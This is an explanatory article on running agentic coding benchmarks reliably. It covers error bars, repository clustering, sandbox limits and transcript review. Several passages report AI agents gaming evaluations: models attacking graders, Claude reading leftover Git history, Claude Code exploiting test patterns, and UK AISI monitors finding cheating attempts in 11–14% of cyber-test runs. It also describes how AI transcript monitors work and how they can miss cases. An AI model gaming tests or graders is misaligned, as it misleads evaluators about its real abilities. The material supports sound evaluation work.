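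If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 307 would suggest a true success rate below about 1% for this attacker. That estimate applies to Opus 5.5 with these instructions and one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. More attempts per task would probably break more tasks. In the hardened Terminal-Bench tasks, Opus 5 with the grader's code succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts but broke 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three tries.

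The attacker's knowledge can change the result even more. Zeng and colleagues also hardened 53 tasks from KernelBench, which asks agents to speed up programs for graphics processors. Opus 5 never succeeded in attacking the hardened tasks when it knew only the task or had published exploits, but it succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when it had the grader's code. An evaluator who had tried only attacks without the grader's code would have concluded that the tasks were secure.

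## How many tasks, environments and repeats are needed

Even with sound tasks and a secure grader, a score depends partly on luck. A different set of tasks would have given a different score, and so might a second run on the same tasks. Evaluators have to choose how many tasks to use, how many repositories or other environments to take them from, and how many times to repeat each task.

### Three sources of chance error

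*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The score is then an estimate of the agent's pass rate on the whole pool, and it can be off for three reasons. The sample may contain a larger share of easy tasks than the pool does. The agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. And tasks from the same repository tend to pass or fail together, so ten tasks from one repository provide less information than ten from different repositories.

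In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a study from Meta, Wang (2025) points out that the choice of tasks adds no error if people care only about those exact tasks, for example because each one is an important open problem. Usually they want to know how good the agent is at a kind of work, so the choice does add error. Wang criticizes the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on repeats alone.

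Benchmark tasks are not a random sample, though. The tasks in SWE-bench come from popular Python projects and passed a series of filters, so even a correct interval is weak evidence of how an agent would do on other kinds of software.

### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. For n independent tasks, each run once, and a pass rate of p:

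standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. At a pass rate of 50%, 100 tasks give a standard error of √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points, so the margin is about ±10 points. With 500 tasks it is about ±4.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

An evaluator can also run each task K times and average the results. The formula then becomes:

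standard error = √((T + R/K) / n)

T measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this agent, and R measures how much repeats of the same task differ. With one run per task, T and R add up to p(1 − p). More repeats reduce only R's contribution to the variance (the square of the standard error). Miller gives an example in which the agent's chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four runs by half, and unlimited runs by only two thirds.

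An evaluator who treats 100 tasks with five runs each as 500 separate tasks will get a standard error that is too small, because repeats of the same task are not independent. The usual remedy is to average the repeats for each task and calculate the standard error from those averages.

### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an unchanged agent's score varies between runs. They tested three open models in two harnesses, each at two temperature settings. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word.) They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total.

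The highest and lowest of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation of the ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

The scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model give the same output every time. Model servers process many requests in parallel, and small rounding differences can change which token (a word or part of a word) comes next. In one pair of runs on a Django task, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then chose "search" in one run and "check" in the other. In the first run, the model put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second run passed.

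Lowering the temperature can change the skill being measured. One model's average score in one harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature was set to zero. Miller advises against adjusting the temperature just to reduce noise.

These results cast doubt on many claimed gains of two or three points. Suppose two equally good agents each attempt the 500 tasks once, and each agent's score varies between runs by the median standard deviation of 1.5 points. The gap between their scores then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points, so a gap of up to about 4.2 points (two standard deviations) is unsurprising. A gain of two or three points may still be real, but a single run of each agent can't establish it.

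Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated that an evaluator needs about nine runs of the full benchmark per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point gain takes 36 runs per agent, while a ten-point gain might be detectable with one.

Those numbers account only for repeats. Nine runs can show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but it might not be better on 500 others. The models in the study averaged between 16% and 64%, and an agent that passes nearly every task has less room to vary. Unequal time and memory limits can also add variation.

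### Tasks that share a repository

A standard correction for tasks that succeed or fail together is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of tasks per repository, and r is the correlation between results on tasks from the same repository. If r is 0, tasks from the same repository count as independent. If r is 1, every task in a repository gives the same result, so the whole repository counts as one task. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

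Nguyen's experiment used 231 tasks from 15 repositories, an average of 15.4 tasks per repository. With an assumed correlation r of 0.1 between results from the same repository, the design effect is 1 + 14.4 × 0.1 = 2.44, so the 231 tasks give about as much precision as 95 independent ones. At a pass rate of 50%, this correlation widens the margin of error from about ±6.4 percentage points to ±10.

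Even 95 is too high, because the formula assumes repositories of equal size. The largest repository in Nguyen's set has 65 tasks, and three have only one. The correction for unequal sizes replaces m with the size of each task's repository, averaged over all tasks. That average is 38.9, which reduces the equivalent number of independent tasks to about 48.

The value of r also matters a great deal. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated a median r of 0.034 from 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. At that value, Nguyen's tasks would be worth about 100 independent ones, even with the unequal repositories. Much of the correlation came from some repositories having harder tasks than others, and the median fell to 0.012 after Qiu adjusted for difficulty. But r was about 0.74 for math problems generated from shared templates, so extra variants of a problem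 added little.

Qiu then compared ways of drawing 40 tasks. The score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points when the tasks were drawn at random. When 20 tasks came from each of two repositories, the standard deviation was 9.0 points, so the score was about as precise as one from 26 random tasks. Drawing five tasks from each of eight repositories gave a slightly lower standard deviation than a random draw, because it covered eight of the ten repositories that had enough tasks.

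Evaluators can also calculate the uncertainty afterward by repeatedly resampling whole repositories from their results, but this works poorly when there are few repositories. In Qiu's test, intervals that should have contained the right score 95% of the time did so only 53% of the time with two repositories, and never with one, because results from a single repository contain no information about how repositories differ. Qiu found that earlier public results can supply this information. Using ten past submissions, Qiu predicted the effect of concentrating tasks in a few repositories to within 3% for a typical new submission, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Three submissions worked nearly as well.

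### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, evaluators can compare them task by task. This is called pairing, and it usually makes the comparison more precise because both agents tend to find the same tasks hard. If A and B are the standard errors of the two scores and c is the correlation between the agents' results, then:

standard error of the difference = √(A² + B² − 2cAB)

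An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term. A positive correlation makes the paired standard error smaller at no extra cost.

Nguyen gives an example from early work with a larger Gemma model, in which one configuration passed 44 of 70 tasks and another passed 37 of the same 70, a gap of 10 percentage points. Ten tasks were passed only by the first configuration and three only by the second. Treating the two sets of results as independent gives a standard error of about 8.3 points for the gap. Pairing the results by task reduces it to about 5.0, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 20 points.

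The result is borderline, and the interval is rough because it rests on only 13 disagreements. An exact test gave a p-value of 0.09, so equally good configurations would disagree at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. The gap was also the largest of five comparisons, and Nguyen had developed the winning configuration while looking at results on the same tasks.

A small benchmark can detect only large gaps between agents. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) explains that an exact test at the 5% level needs at least six tasks that only one of the two agents solves, all in favor of the same agent. The smallest detectable gap on n tasks is therefore 6/n, or 12.5 points for 48 tasks. Usually each agent solves some tasks that the other doesn't, so in practice the gap must be larger. In the paper's simulations with 48 SWE-bench tasks, an 80% chance of detection required a true gap of 20.7 points.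 By the same test, the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, run once each, couldn't establish a gap smaller than about 9 points.

Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of the difference between two scores on the same tasks is about the same as the standard error of one score. On 500 tasks at a pass rate of 50%, that is about 2.2 points, so a difference has to exceed about 4.4 points, or two standard errors, to be distinguishable from noise. This standard error includes variation from the choice of tasks and from repeated runs, but not from the choice of repositories.

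When tasks are grouped by repository, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the design effect to the differences between two agents' scores instead of to the scores themselves. The correlation r can be quite different for the two. If a change helps about equally everywhere, r will be near zero for the differences, even if some repositories are much harder than others. If the change helps in only a few repositories, r will be high.

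### Planning the number of tasks

The chance that an experiment detects a real difference is called its power. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent tasks needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + R₁/K + R₂/K) / d²

The smallest difference worth detecting is d, D measures how much the true gap between the agents varies from task to task, R₁ and R₂ are the two agents' variances across repeated runs, and K is the number of runs per task. In Miller's example, D is 1/9 and there is no repeat noise, so detecting a gap of three points takes about 969 tasks. The inputs are hypothetical but reasonable, and the result suggests that a 500-task benchmark is too small for many of the comparisons people make with it. If the tasks share repositories, the required number of tasks must also be multiplied by the design effect of the differences.

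### When to add tasks, repositories or repeats

Repeats are usually the cheapest addition because nobody has to write or check anything new, but their value depends on the question.

Nguyen ran the unchanged baseline agent of drydock-eval eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never passed 83 of the tasks and passed 10 every time, so all the variation between repeats came from the other 35. For most tasks, further repeats would probably have given the same result.

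Repeating tasks adds little precision to the estimate of this agent's pass rate, because repeat noise made up only about a third of the variance of a single run. Running all 128 tasks once gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, before any correction for repositories. By the formula for repeats, unlimited repeats would lower it only to about 2.8, while running 256 tasks once each would lower it to about 2.5.

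Repeats help more when comparing two similar agents, because running both on the same tasks cancels much of the variation in task difficulty but none of the noise between repeats. Wang compared two training runs started from the same model, using SWE-bench Verified. The error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth as large as the error from repeats, so averaging 36 runs per task would cut the total error to about a quarter of what it is with one run.

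Repeating each task improves precision only up to a limit. In Miller's example of a comparison on 198 tasks, going from one run per task to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6 points.

The benefit of adding tasks from the same repositories is also limited. As the number of tasks per repository grows, the equivalent number of independent tasks approaches the number of repositories divided by r. With 15 repositories and an r of 0.1, that limit is 150, even if the evaluator adds thousands of tasks. An evaluator who is already close to the limit needs new repositories to improve much further.

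Researchers can easily base a power calculation on the wrong unit. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of how review comments affect code editing, originally calculated how many pairs of runs it needed and reached that number by repeating 36 tasks. Its final analysis treats the task as the unit, so the planned power no longer applied. The paper acknowledges that more tasks would have raised the power but more repeats would not.

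### Why the leader tends to fall back

The best score in a group is usually too high, because coming first takes luck as well as skill. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking 173 models. The top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high, and seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than that. The data were insufficient to rank the 13 models in the leading group.

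The same thing happens when developers try several changes to an agent and keep the best. Nguyen made three attempts to improve the drydock-eval baseline. Each began with a screen that ran the baseline and several variants twice on the same 48 tasks. Nguyen then ran the baseline and the variant with the most passes on tasks that weren't in the screen, with four runs per task.

| Leading variant | Variants in the screen | Lead in the screen | Gain on new tasks | p-value on new tasks |
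|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points | 0.60 |
| Changed file editing | 2 | +1.0 points | −0.39 points | 0.60 |
| Added a sub-agent step | 2 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points | 0.04 |

None of the three met the standard for confirmation, which included a p-value of at most 0.025. Two of the leads disappeared altogether.

Chance could have produced leads like these. Nguyen estimates that if no variant differed from the baseline, the best of five would still lead by 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2. A lead of 6.2 points or more would appear in about 9% of such five-variant screens.

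All five variants beat the baseline in the first screen, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they were all compared with the same baseline result, 19 passes in 96 runs. The baseline did better in both later screens, so its first result may have been low by chance, which would have made every variant look better.

Ranking the variants properly would have taken about 830 runs per variant, nearly nine times as many as the screen used. Nguyen concludes that small screens are useful for removing broken versions, but that the evidence has to come from confirmation on new tasks.

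### Rules fixed in advance

Nguyen wrote down the tasks, the analysis and the standard for success before each confirmation, and did not read the results until the runs had finished. To pass, a variant had to gain at least 3.45 points, with a p-value of at most 0.025 in a test that accounted for repositories. At least three repositories had to improve, and the overall gain had to stay positive when any one repository was excluded. There were also limits on extra running time and infrastructure errors.

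Simulations run beforehand show why evaluators should also choose the tasks in advance. When a variant had no effect and tasks were interchangeable, it passed the rule less than 2% of the time. If the evaluator could drop the worst tasks after seeing the results, a useless variant passed 32% of the time with 72 tasks and 41% with 200. Evaluators sometimes have good reason to drop a broken task, but they need to decide which tasks are broken without knowing which agent benefits.

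The third variant shows that a strict rule can miss a likely improvement. It passed 118 of its 512 runs, compared with 97 for the baseline, a gain of 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from repeats alone. The two versions therefore very probably differ on those 128 tasks. But the gain was uneven across the 19 repositories, and the test that accounted for this gave a p-value of 0.04, which is weaker evidence that the gain would carry over to other repositories.

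A less strict evaluator might have accepted this variant, and it may well be a real improvement. Before the run, Nguyen had estimated that the test would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time. But this was the third attempt, and Nguyen had built the variant after seeing the second attempt's results on the same tasks. Testing it again would require new tasks, and only 100 of the 579 in the pool had never been used. Those 100 came from just six repositories, with 68 from a single repository.

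### "No difference detected" does not mean "equal"

A p-value above the chosen threshold means the data didn't rule out chance. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, explains that an ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the idea of no effect but never for it. If a comparison of two agents gives a p-value above the threshold, the agents may be equally good, or the experiment may have been too small to separate them.

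The confidence interval helps to distinguish two setups that perform alike from a test too small to detect a difference. Nguyen first compared the baseline on two kinds of machine using 24 tasks. The solve rates were similar, but the intervals for the difference were more than 33 points wide, so even a large difference could have gone unnoticed.

The later experiment on 231 tasks was much more informative. It tested four ways a developer's setup might format prompts differently from the competition's official scorer. One removed the model's earlier reasoning from every request. The model attempted every task four times with each of the four versions and with the reference, for 4,620 runs in total. Nguyen registered the design and analysis before the first run.

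No version differed detectably from the reference. The largest estimated change was a drop of 2.1 points in the version without the earlier reasoning, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +0.4. When widened to allow for four comparisons, the intervals extended to a drop of 5.1 points for that version and a gain of 3.5 points for another. Nguyen therefore reports that "no difference was detected" and does not call the versions equal.

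To claim that two agents are practically equal, evaluators can use an equivalence test, which *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes as a test of whether any difference is too small to matter. The evaluator first chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, then claims equivalence only if the data rule out a larger one.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tests whether written background about a repository improves an agent's work. Claude's pass rate on 15 tasks was 53.3% without the files and 55.6% with each of two ways of providing them (p = 1.000). With so few tasks, that result alone would be weak evidence that the pass rates are equal, so the study also checks whether the interval for each difference fits within a set margin.

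The choice of margin can change which results count as equivalent. If Nguyen had set a margin of five points beforehand, three of the four prompt versions would have counted as equivalent to the reference. The fourth, the version without the earlier reasoning, would have narrowly missed because its interval reached −5.1.

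## Running thousands of sandboxes under equal conditions

Repeated runs average out luck, but they can't correct for differences between the machines the agents ran on. An agent that compiles a large program needs the right compiler and enough memory, processor time and working time. If the sandbox lacks any of these, the agent can fail even if it knows what to do. Two agents with different limits are in effect taking different tests, even when the tasks and graders are identical.

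In September 2025, the agent developer OpenBlock Labs seemed to take first place on Terminal-Bench. The company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, while most tasks had a five-minute limit. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three. The benchmark's team withdrew the score, and the company came first again after resubmitting with the correct limits. The extra time meant the original score couldn't be compared fairly with other entries, but it probably didn't decide the ranking.

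The installed software, including the harness, also affects results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's accuracy on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the findings of published research, was about 40% higher with one version of the Codex harness than with a later one.

### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0

A container's two memory settings specify how much memory the system guarantees it and how much it can use before the system kills it. On its cluster, Anthropic set both to the amount recommended for each task, so even a momentary spike could end a run. Up to 6% of tasks failed with infrastructure errors. The scores also didn't match the official leaderboard, whose sandbox provider tolerated brief spikes.

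Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes the experiment that followed, published in February 2026. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit at all. It gives figures for three of them:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
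|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented spurious crashes. The success rate barely changed because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the success rate rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The extra resources also made the tasks easier by letting the agent use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

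One task asks for a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some agents install the standard Python data science packages, and under tight memory limits the sandbox runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others do the math with Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. Tight limits favor agents that work this way, while generous limits favor agents that make good use of the resources available. Anthropic considers both abilities worth testing, as long as evaluators say which one they tested.

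The effect is smaller when tasks need fewer resources. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models but did not rigorously test models from other companies. It advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups are documented and match.

Sandbox conditions are often unequal. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes with 2 processors and 8 GB of memory for most benchmarks, but 32 processors and 48 GB for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The larger allocation may be a sensible way to prevent crashes, but it could also make some tasks easier.

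### Choosing the limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guaranteed amount of resources and the kill limit separately. It also recommends that evaluators run the tasks at both levels and set the levels close enough that the two scores differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount kept the difference within noise. It also removed nearly two thirds of the infrastructure errors and kept some pressure on agents to work efficiently.

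For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues used a simpler rule and generally raised limits that had been too tight to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. They did not tune each task further because that would have required many more runs and another subjective choice. The rule ensures that a known solution can finish, but an agent may still run out of time because it also has to find the solution.

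At the standard time limits in version 2.1, more than half of all failed runs ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code, though the harnesses ran different sets of models. Buchanan and colleagues then allowed up to 32 times as long. With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness had led the simpler Terminus harness by about 20 points at the standard limits, and most of that gap disappeared. With GPT-5.4 mini, a 30-point gap shrank to 5. Most of Codex's advantage therefore came from speed, which matters to users, rather than from an ability to do more tasks.

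Terminal-Bench 3.0 had a similar problem. Justin Bauer, a reviewer for the benchmark, writes that some tasks failed because the budget didn't cover the work. The eight-hour limit in version 4.0 came from Anthropic's method, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the calibration. The team first gave the tasks far more time, memory and processor power than they should need, then chose a lower setting that left the scores unchanged. Anthropic's recommended limit keeps the score close to the one under tight resources, while Terminal-Bench 4.0 keeps it close to the one under ample resources. The newer benchmark therefore better measures what agents can eventually do, but is less useful for measuring how efficiently they do it. The setting also depends on the models used to choose it. Sonnet 5 still timed out sometimes, and its running times varied widely.

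### Different prompts without an error

A local copy of an evaluation can also send the model different text from the official version, even when every run finishes and gets a grade. Nguyen encountered this while preparing for a competition that allowed one official submission a day. The local model's name contained "gemma4", which made the agent software label the results of tool calls differently. This wasn't apparent from the scores, since the local runs passed 3 and 5 of 24 tasks in two sets, and runs on the competition's type of machine passed 4 both times.

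drydock-eval has eight checks that compare the local requests with the official configuration:

| Check | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Role | The label on the results of tool calls |
| Sampling | Temperature, related settings and token limits |
| Tools | The descriptions of the available tools |
| Shape | The order and structure of messages, and the general instructions |
| Template | The finished prompt, after the server has formatted it |
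| Thoughts | Whether the model's earlier reasoning reaches it again |
| Newline | A line break at the end of that reasoning |
| Compaction | When the harness replaces a long history with a summary |

The thoughts check covers a mismatch between the agent software, which stored earlier reasoning in one field, and the model server, which read only another. Without a workaround, the server would silently drop that reasoning. Nguyen introduced such faults to test the checks, which caught 317 of 325. All eight misses were template changes that left the prompt the same length, in cases where the check had only the token count. Comparing the tokens themselves caught every template fault.

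Nguyen's 231-task experiment compared four such differences with the official prompts:

| Difference from the official prompts | Requests changed | Change in pass rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Different label on tool results | 89% | −0.3 (−2.8 to +2.2) |
| No summaries of long histories | 21% | +0.2 (−2.0 to +2.5) |
| Earlier reasoning removed | 90% | −2.1 (−4.4 to +0.4) |
| Different template | 85% | +0.8 (−1.4 to +2.9) |

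None of the four changes was detectable, but the experiment couldn't rule out a drop of about five points, which could still change a close ranking. The result also covers only one small model with one set of agent instructions.

Removing the earlier reasoning increased the average run time from 78 to 137 seconds, and 11.5% of runs reached the five-minute limit without passing, compared with 1.8% for the reference. With a tighter limit, the same difference in prompts might have lowered the score much more.

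### Which runs count

Among thousands of runs, some will break for reasons unrelated to the agent. Nguyen's experiment stopped three times: when the evaluator reached its limit on open files, when something else on the shared computer ended it, and when the model server ran out of memory. An evaluator has to decide whether to count each broken run as a failure or exclude it as void.

*SpecPath* (2026), a test of whether agents cope with requirements that change during a conversation, uses these rules:

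| What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent ran out of time | Failure |
| The agent left no patch, or one that could not be applied | Failure |
| The agent's program ended with an error | Failure |
| The tests rejected the patch | Failure |
| The model provider failed to deliver | Void |
| The evaluator's own software or the grading infrastructure broke | Void |
| The run's records were invalid | Void |

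Counting void runs as failures instead of leaving them out can greatly lower the pass rate. Of 1,470 planned runs, 276 were void, and 928 of the other 1,194 passed. The pass rate is 77.7% without the void runs and 63.1% if they count as failures. The provider failures were also concentrated in two of the seven models. Leaving out void runs is fair if they would have passed about as often as the rest, but *SpecPath* acknowledges that its data can't establish this.

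*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) instead keeps every error in the total. On Terminal-Bench 1.1, the tests for five tasks timed out with both harnesses in the comparison, which lowered both scores but left the gap between them unchanged. Two other errors occurred only with Codex, so they affected the gap, whether or not Codex caused them.

Evaluators sometimes leave out whole tasks. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

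Retrying a run after the provider fails is usually harmless, but retrying a run that the agent broke gives the agent another chance. Suppose an agent passes 50% of its runs, fails 30% normally and crashes the sandbox in the other 20% by using too much memory. If the evaluator voids the crashes and allows up to three attempts, the pass rate rises to 62%. *SpecPath* limits this bias by retrying only provider failures and keeping the first complete run instead of the best one. It allows at most three tries, all with the same budget.

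The number of retries also has to be the same for every agent. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, three harnesses had up to three retries and 45 minutes per task, while a fourth had one retry and five hours.

Counting interrupted runs as failures is a useful way to check how much they could affect the results. Nguyen reran 24 interrupted jobs once each, then recalculated the results with those runs counted as failures, first for the changed prompts and then for the reference. No estimate changed by more than about 0.1 points.

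**Timeouts.** A run that reaches the time limit may already contain a correct fix. *SpecPath* counts all such runs as failures, while drydock-eval grades whatever changes the agent has made by then. In Nguyen's experiment, five runs passed after using the full five minutes. When *SpecPath* repeated its timed-out runs with twice the time, 26 of the 32 that produced a valid result passed. It reports these results separately because including them in the main score would mean that only some of the scored runs had the longer limit.

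A refusal is a real result when measuring how much work a model will do for a user, but an evaluator measuring skill needs to count refusals separately. Terminal-Bench avoided the problem by removing the refused tasks, which left a narrower set.

### Runs that affect each other

Each run should start from a clean environment. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the Git history left by earlier runs. Leftover files and caches can also cause failures, and so can sandboxes competing for memory. Runs that fail for a shared reason are not independent, so the usual standard error will be too small.

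Starting each run in a fresh container removes leftover files, but the run is still subject to limits set outside the sandbox. The Laguna developers had to repair some Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench environments because external package sites limited how often the graders could download software. Before release, Bauer ran Terminal-Bench tasks in parallel and back to back, which exposed faults in reference solutions and graders that a single clean run would have missed.

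Anthropic has noticed that pass rates also vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when it is busy. Anthropic has not measured the effect but suggests spreading runs over several days. Evaluators comparing two setups can also alternate them. Nguyen ran all five versions of the prompts back to back on each task and varied their order, so a busy period affected them about equally.

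### Throughput and cost

drydock-eval's rate of about 250 runs per hour depends on running eight jobs at once on an RTX 5090 graphics card, with a small model whose runs average 75 seconds, not counting setup and grading. On four L4 cards, with one job at a time, Nguyen's setup managed 35.2 runs per hour.

Running more jobs at once raises total throughput but slows each job. On the L4 cards, the small model generated about 106 tokens per second for a single request. With 16 requests at once, it generated 858 in total but only 57 for each. An evaluator who doubles the number of parallel jobs may therefore unintentionally reduce how much each job can do within the time limit. This would hardly matter for the small model, since only 0.3% of its runs on the workstation reached the limit, but a larger Gemma model reached it in 12.6% of runs on the competition's development tasks.

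A small model can be much faster per attempt without being much faster per pass. On 26 tasks that both models tried, runs averaged 64 seconds with the small model and 226 seconds with the larger one. But the larger model passed three times as often, so the time per pass was similar, at 496 seconds for the small model and 589 for the larger one. The two models ran on different machines, so the comparison is rough.

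For leading models, the main published cost is the model itself. These are some of the totals for a full evaluation on Terminal-Bench 4.0:

| Model | Pass rate | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 8.0 billion | $4,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $600 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.4% | 3.9 billion | $100 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12.4% | 21.6 billion | $9,600 |

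The two models with equal scores used about the same number of tokens, so the difference in cost comes mostly from their prices. Sonnet 5 was the most expensive because it used so many tokens, partly due to its high reasoning setting. The scores are consistent with five runs per task, or 330 in total, which would put Opus 5.5 at about $14 per run.

Doing 330 runs one after another, at eight hours each, could take up to 110 days. With enough sandboxes and model capacity to run them all at once, they would finish within about eight hours, plus setup and grading. The Terminal-Bench team built Harbor partly because developers kept asking how to run thousands of containers in the cloud.

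## Stating the rules and reading the transcripts

Evaluators have to review the thousands of transcripts their runs produce because no sandbox or grader blocks every route to an undeserved pass. For example, only the transcript could show that one agent had found the telecom labels online. New models may find routes that earlier ones missed, so CAISI recommends review whenever evaluators test a new model, as well as when they adopt a benchmark. Review also turns up ordinary faults, such as a broken tool.

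Reviewers first need a definition of cheating. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, defines it by the evaluator's intent. An unintended solution counts as cheating even if the prompt didn't forbid it, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator intended. Accepting such solutions would also disadvantage models that follow the intent of the instructions. This definition works well for judging a score, but whether the prompt stated the rule also matters when judging a model's conduct.

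### Rules that evaluators intend to enforce

CAISI's procedure begins with the prompt. When CAISI searched its old logs for cheating, it found faults in its own instructions. For example, it had not told agents that they couldn't look up answers or published walkthroughs for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent looks for a hidden string called a flag.

On CVE-Bench, where the agent attacks software through a publicly cataloged flaw, the instructions were too strict. They limited agents to the material provided and barred them from searching for more details about the flaw. CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rule lets agents download and inspect the code but not look up analyses of the flaw or ready-made exploits. Another new rule requires the agent to cause the specified outcome through the named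 flaw, so an agent that crashes the target some other way fails.

Vague rules favor the models that interpret them most loosely. Overly strict rules forbid methods that people use in real work, which can make a model look less capable than it is. CAISI therefore recommends stating every rule the evaluator will enforce and no others. It now puts them in labeled blocks, separate from any hints. The clearer wording also reduced false alarms in its transcript reviews.

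Evaluators then have to enforce the rules, or a model could raise its score by ignoring them. CAISI suggests finding and discarding the affected runs afterward if violations are rare. If they are common, evaluators can add an AI judge to the grading that automatically fails any run that breaks a rule. The choice can affect the score, because if agents cheat mostly on hard tasks, discarding those runs leaves an easier set.

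### CAISI's transcript reviewers

People can't read every transcript, and spot checks easily miss rare behavior. CAISI therefore has language models review the transcripts and people check what they find:

1. The first reviewers are deliberately oversensitive. They might flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differs from the expected one.
2. People check the flagged transcripts and refine the criteria. The reviewer gives the numbers of the relevant messages so that people can find them quickly, and CAISI stores the human verdicts to test later versions.
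3. Several models review each transcript independently. Where they disagree, a rule may be unclear. The finished system still combines their scores, which gives a graded level of confidence and reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake.
4. The reviewers receive the intended solution, the result of the run, and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating.

The last step addressed weaknesses in the reviews. Reviewers had struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and they had flagged legitimate solutions, especially on puzzles that hide flags in unusual ways.

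Starting with an oversensitive reviewer makes sense because people can dismiss false alarms, but they never see the cases the reviewer missed. NIST says people confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported, but that missed cases remain possible. Combining several reviewers helps least when they all tend to overlook the same thing.

Other evaluators have adopted similar methods. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with UK AISI and others on building and testing these reviewers. The paper includes examples that use Inspect Scout, open-source transcript analysis software that UK AISI built with Meridian Labs.

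*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) offers some evidence on how AI judges compare with simpler methods of detecting cheating. Agents were given 154 hard programming problems and could read and edit most of the tests. The study compared a language model that judged the final program with a set of hidden tests and an alarm for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Some honest programs failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, a program written by Claude Code passed all the tests by exploiting a pattern in them.

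People reviewed every solution that at least one method flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so cheating that every method missed could have gone uncounted. The judge's job was also easier than reading a long transcript, because the judge received only the problem and the finished program.

### Cheating attempts in AISI's cyber tests

UK AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. The agents had to find a flag by breaking into simulated systems, but only within a stated scope and set of rules. No prompt encouraged them to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives the results for 475 runs of each model:

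| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
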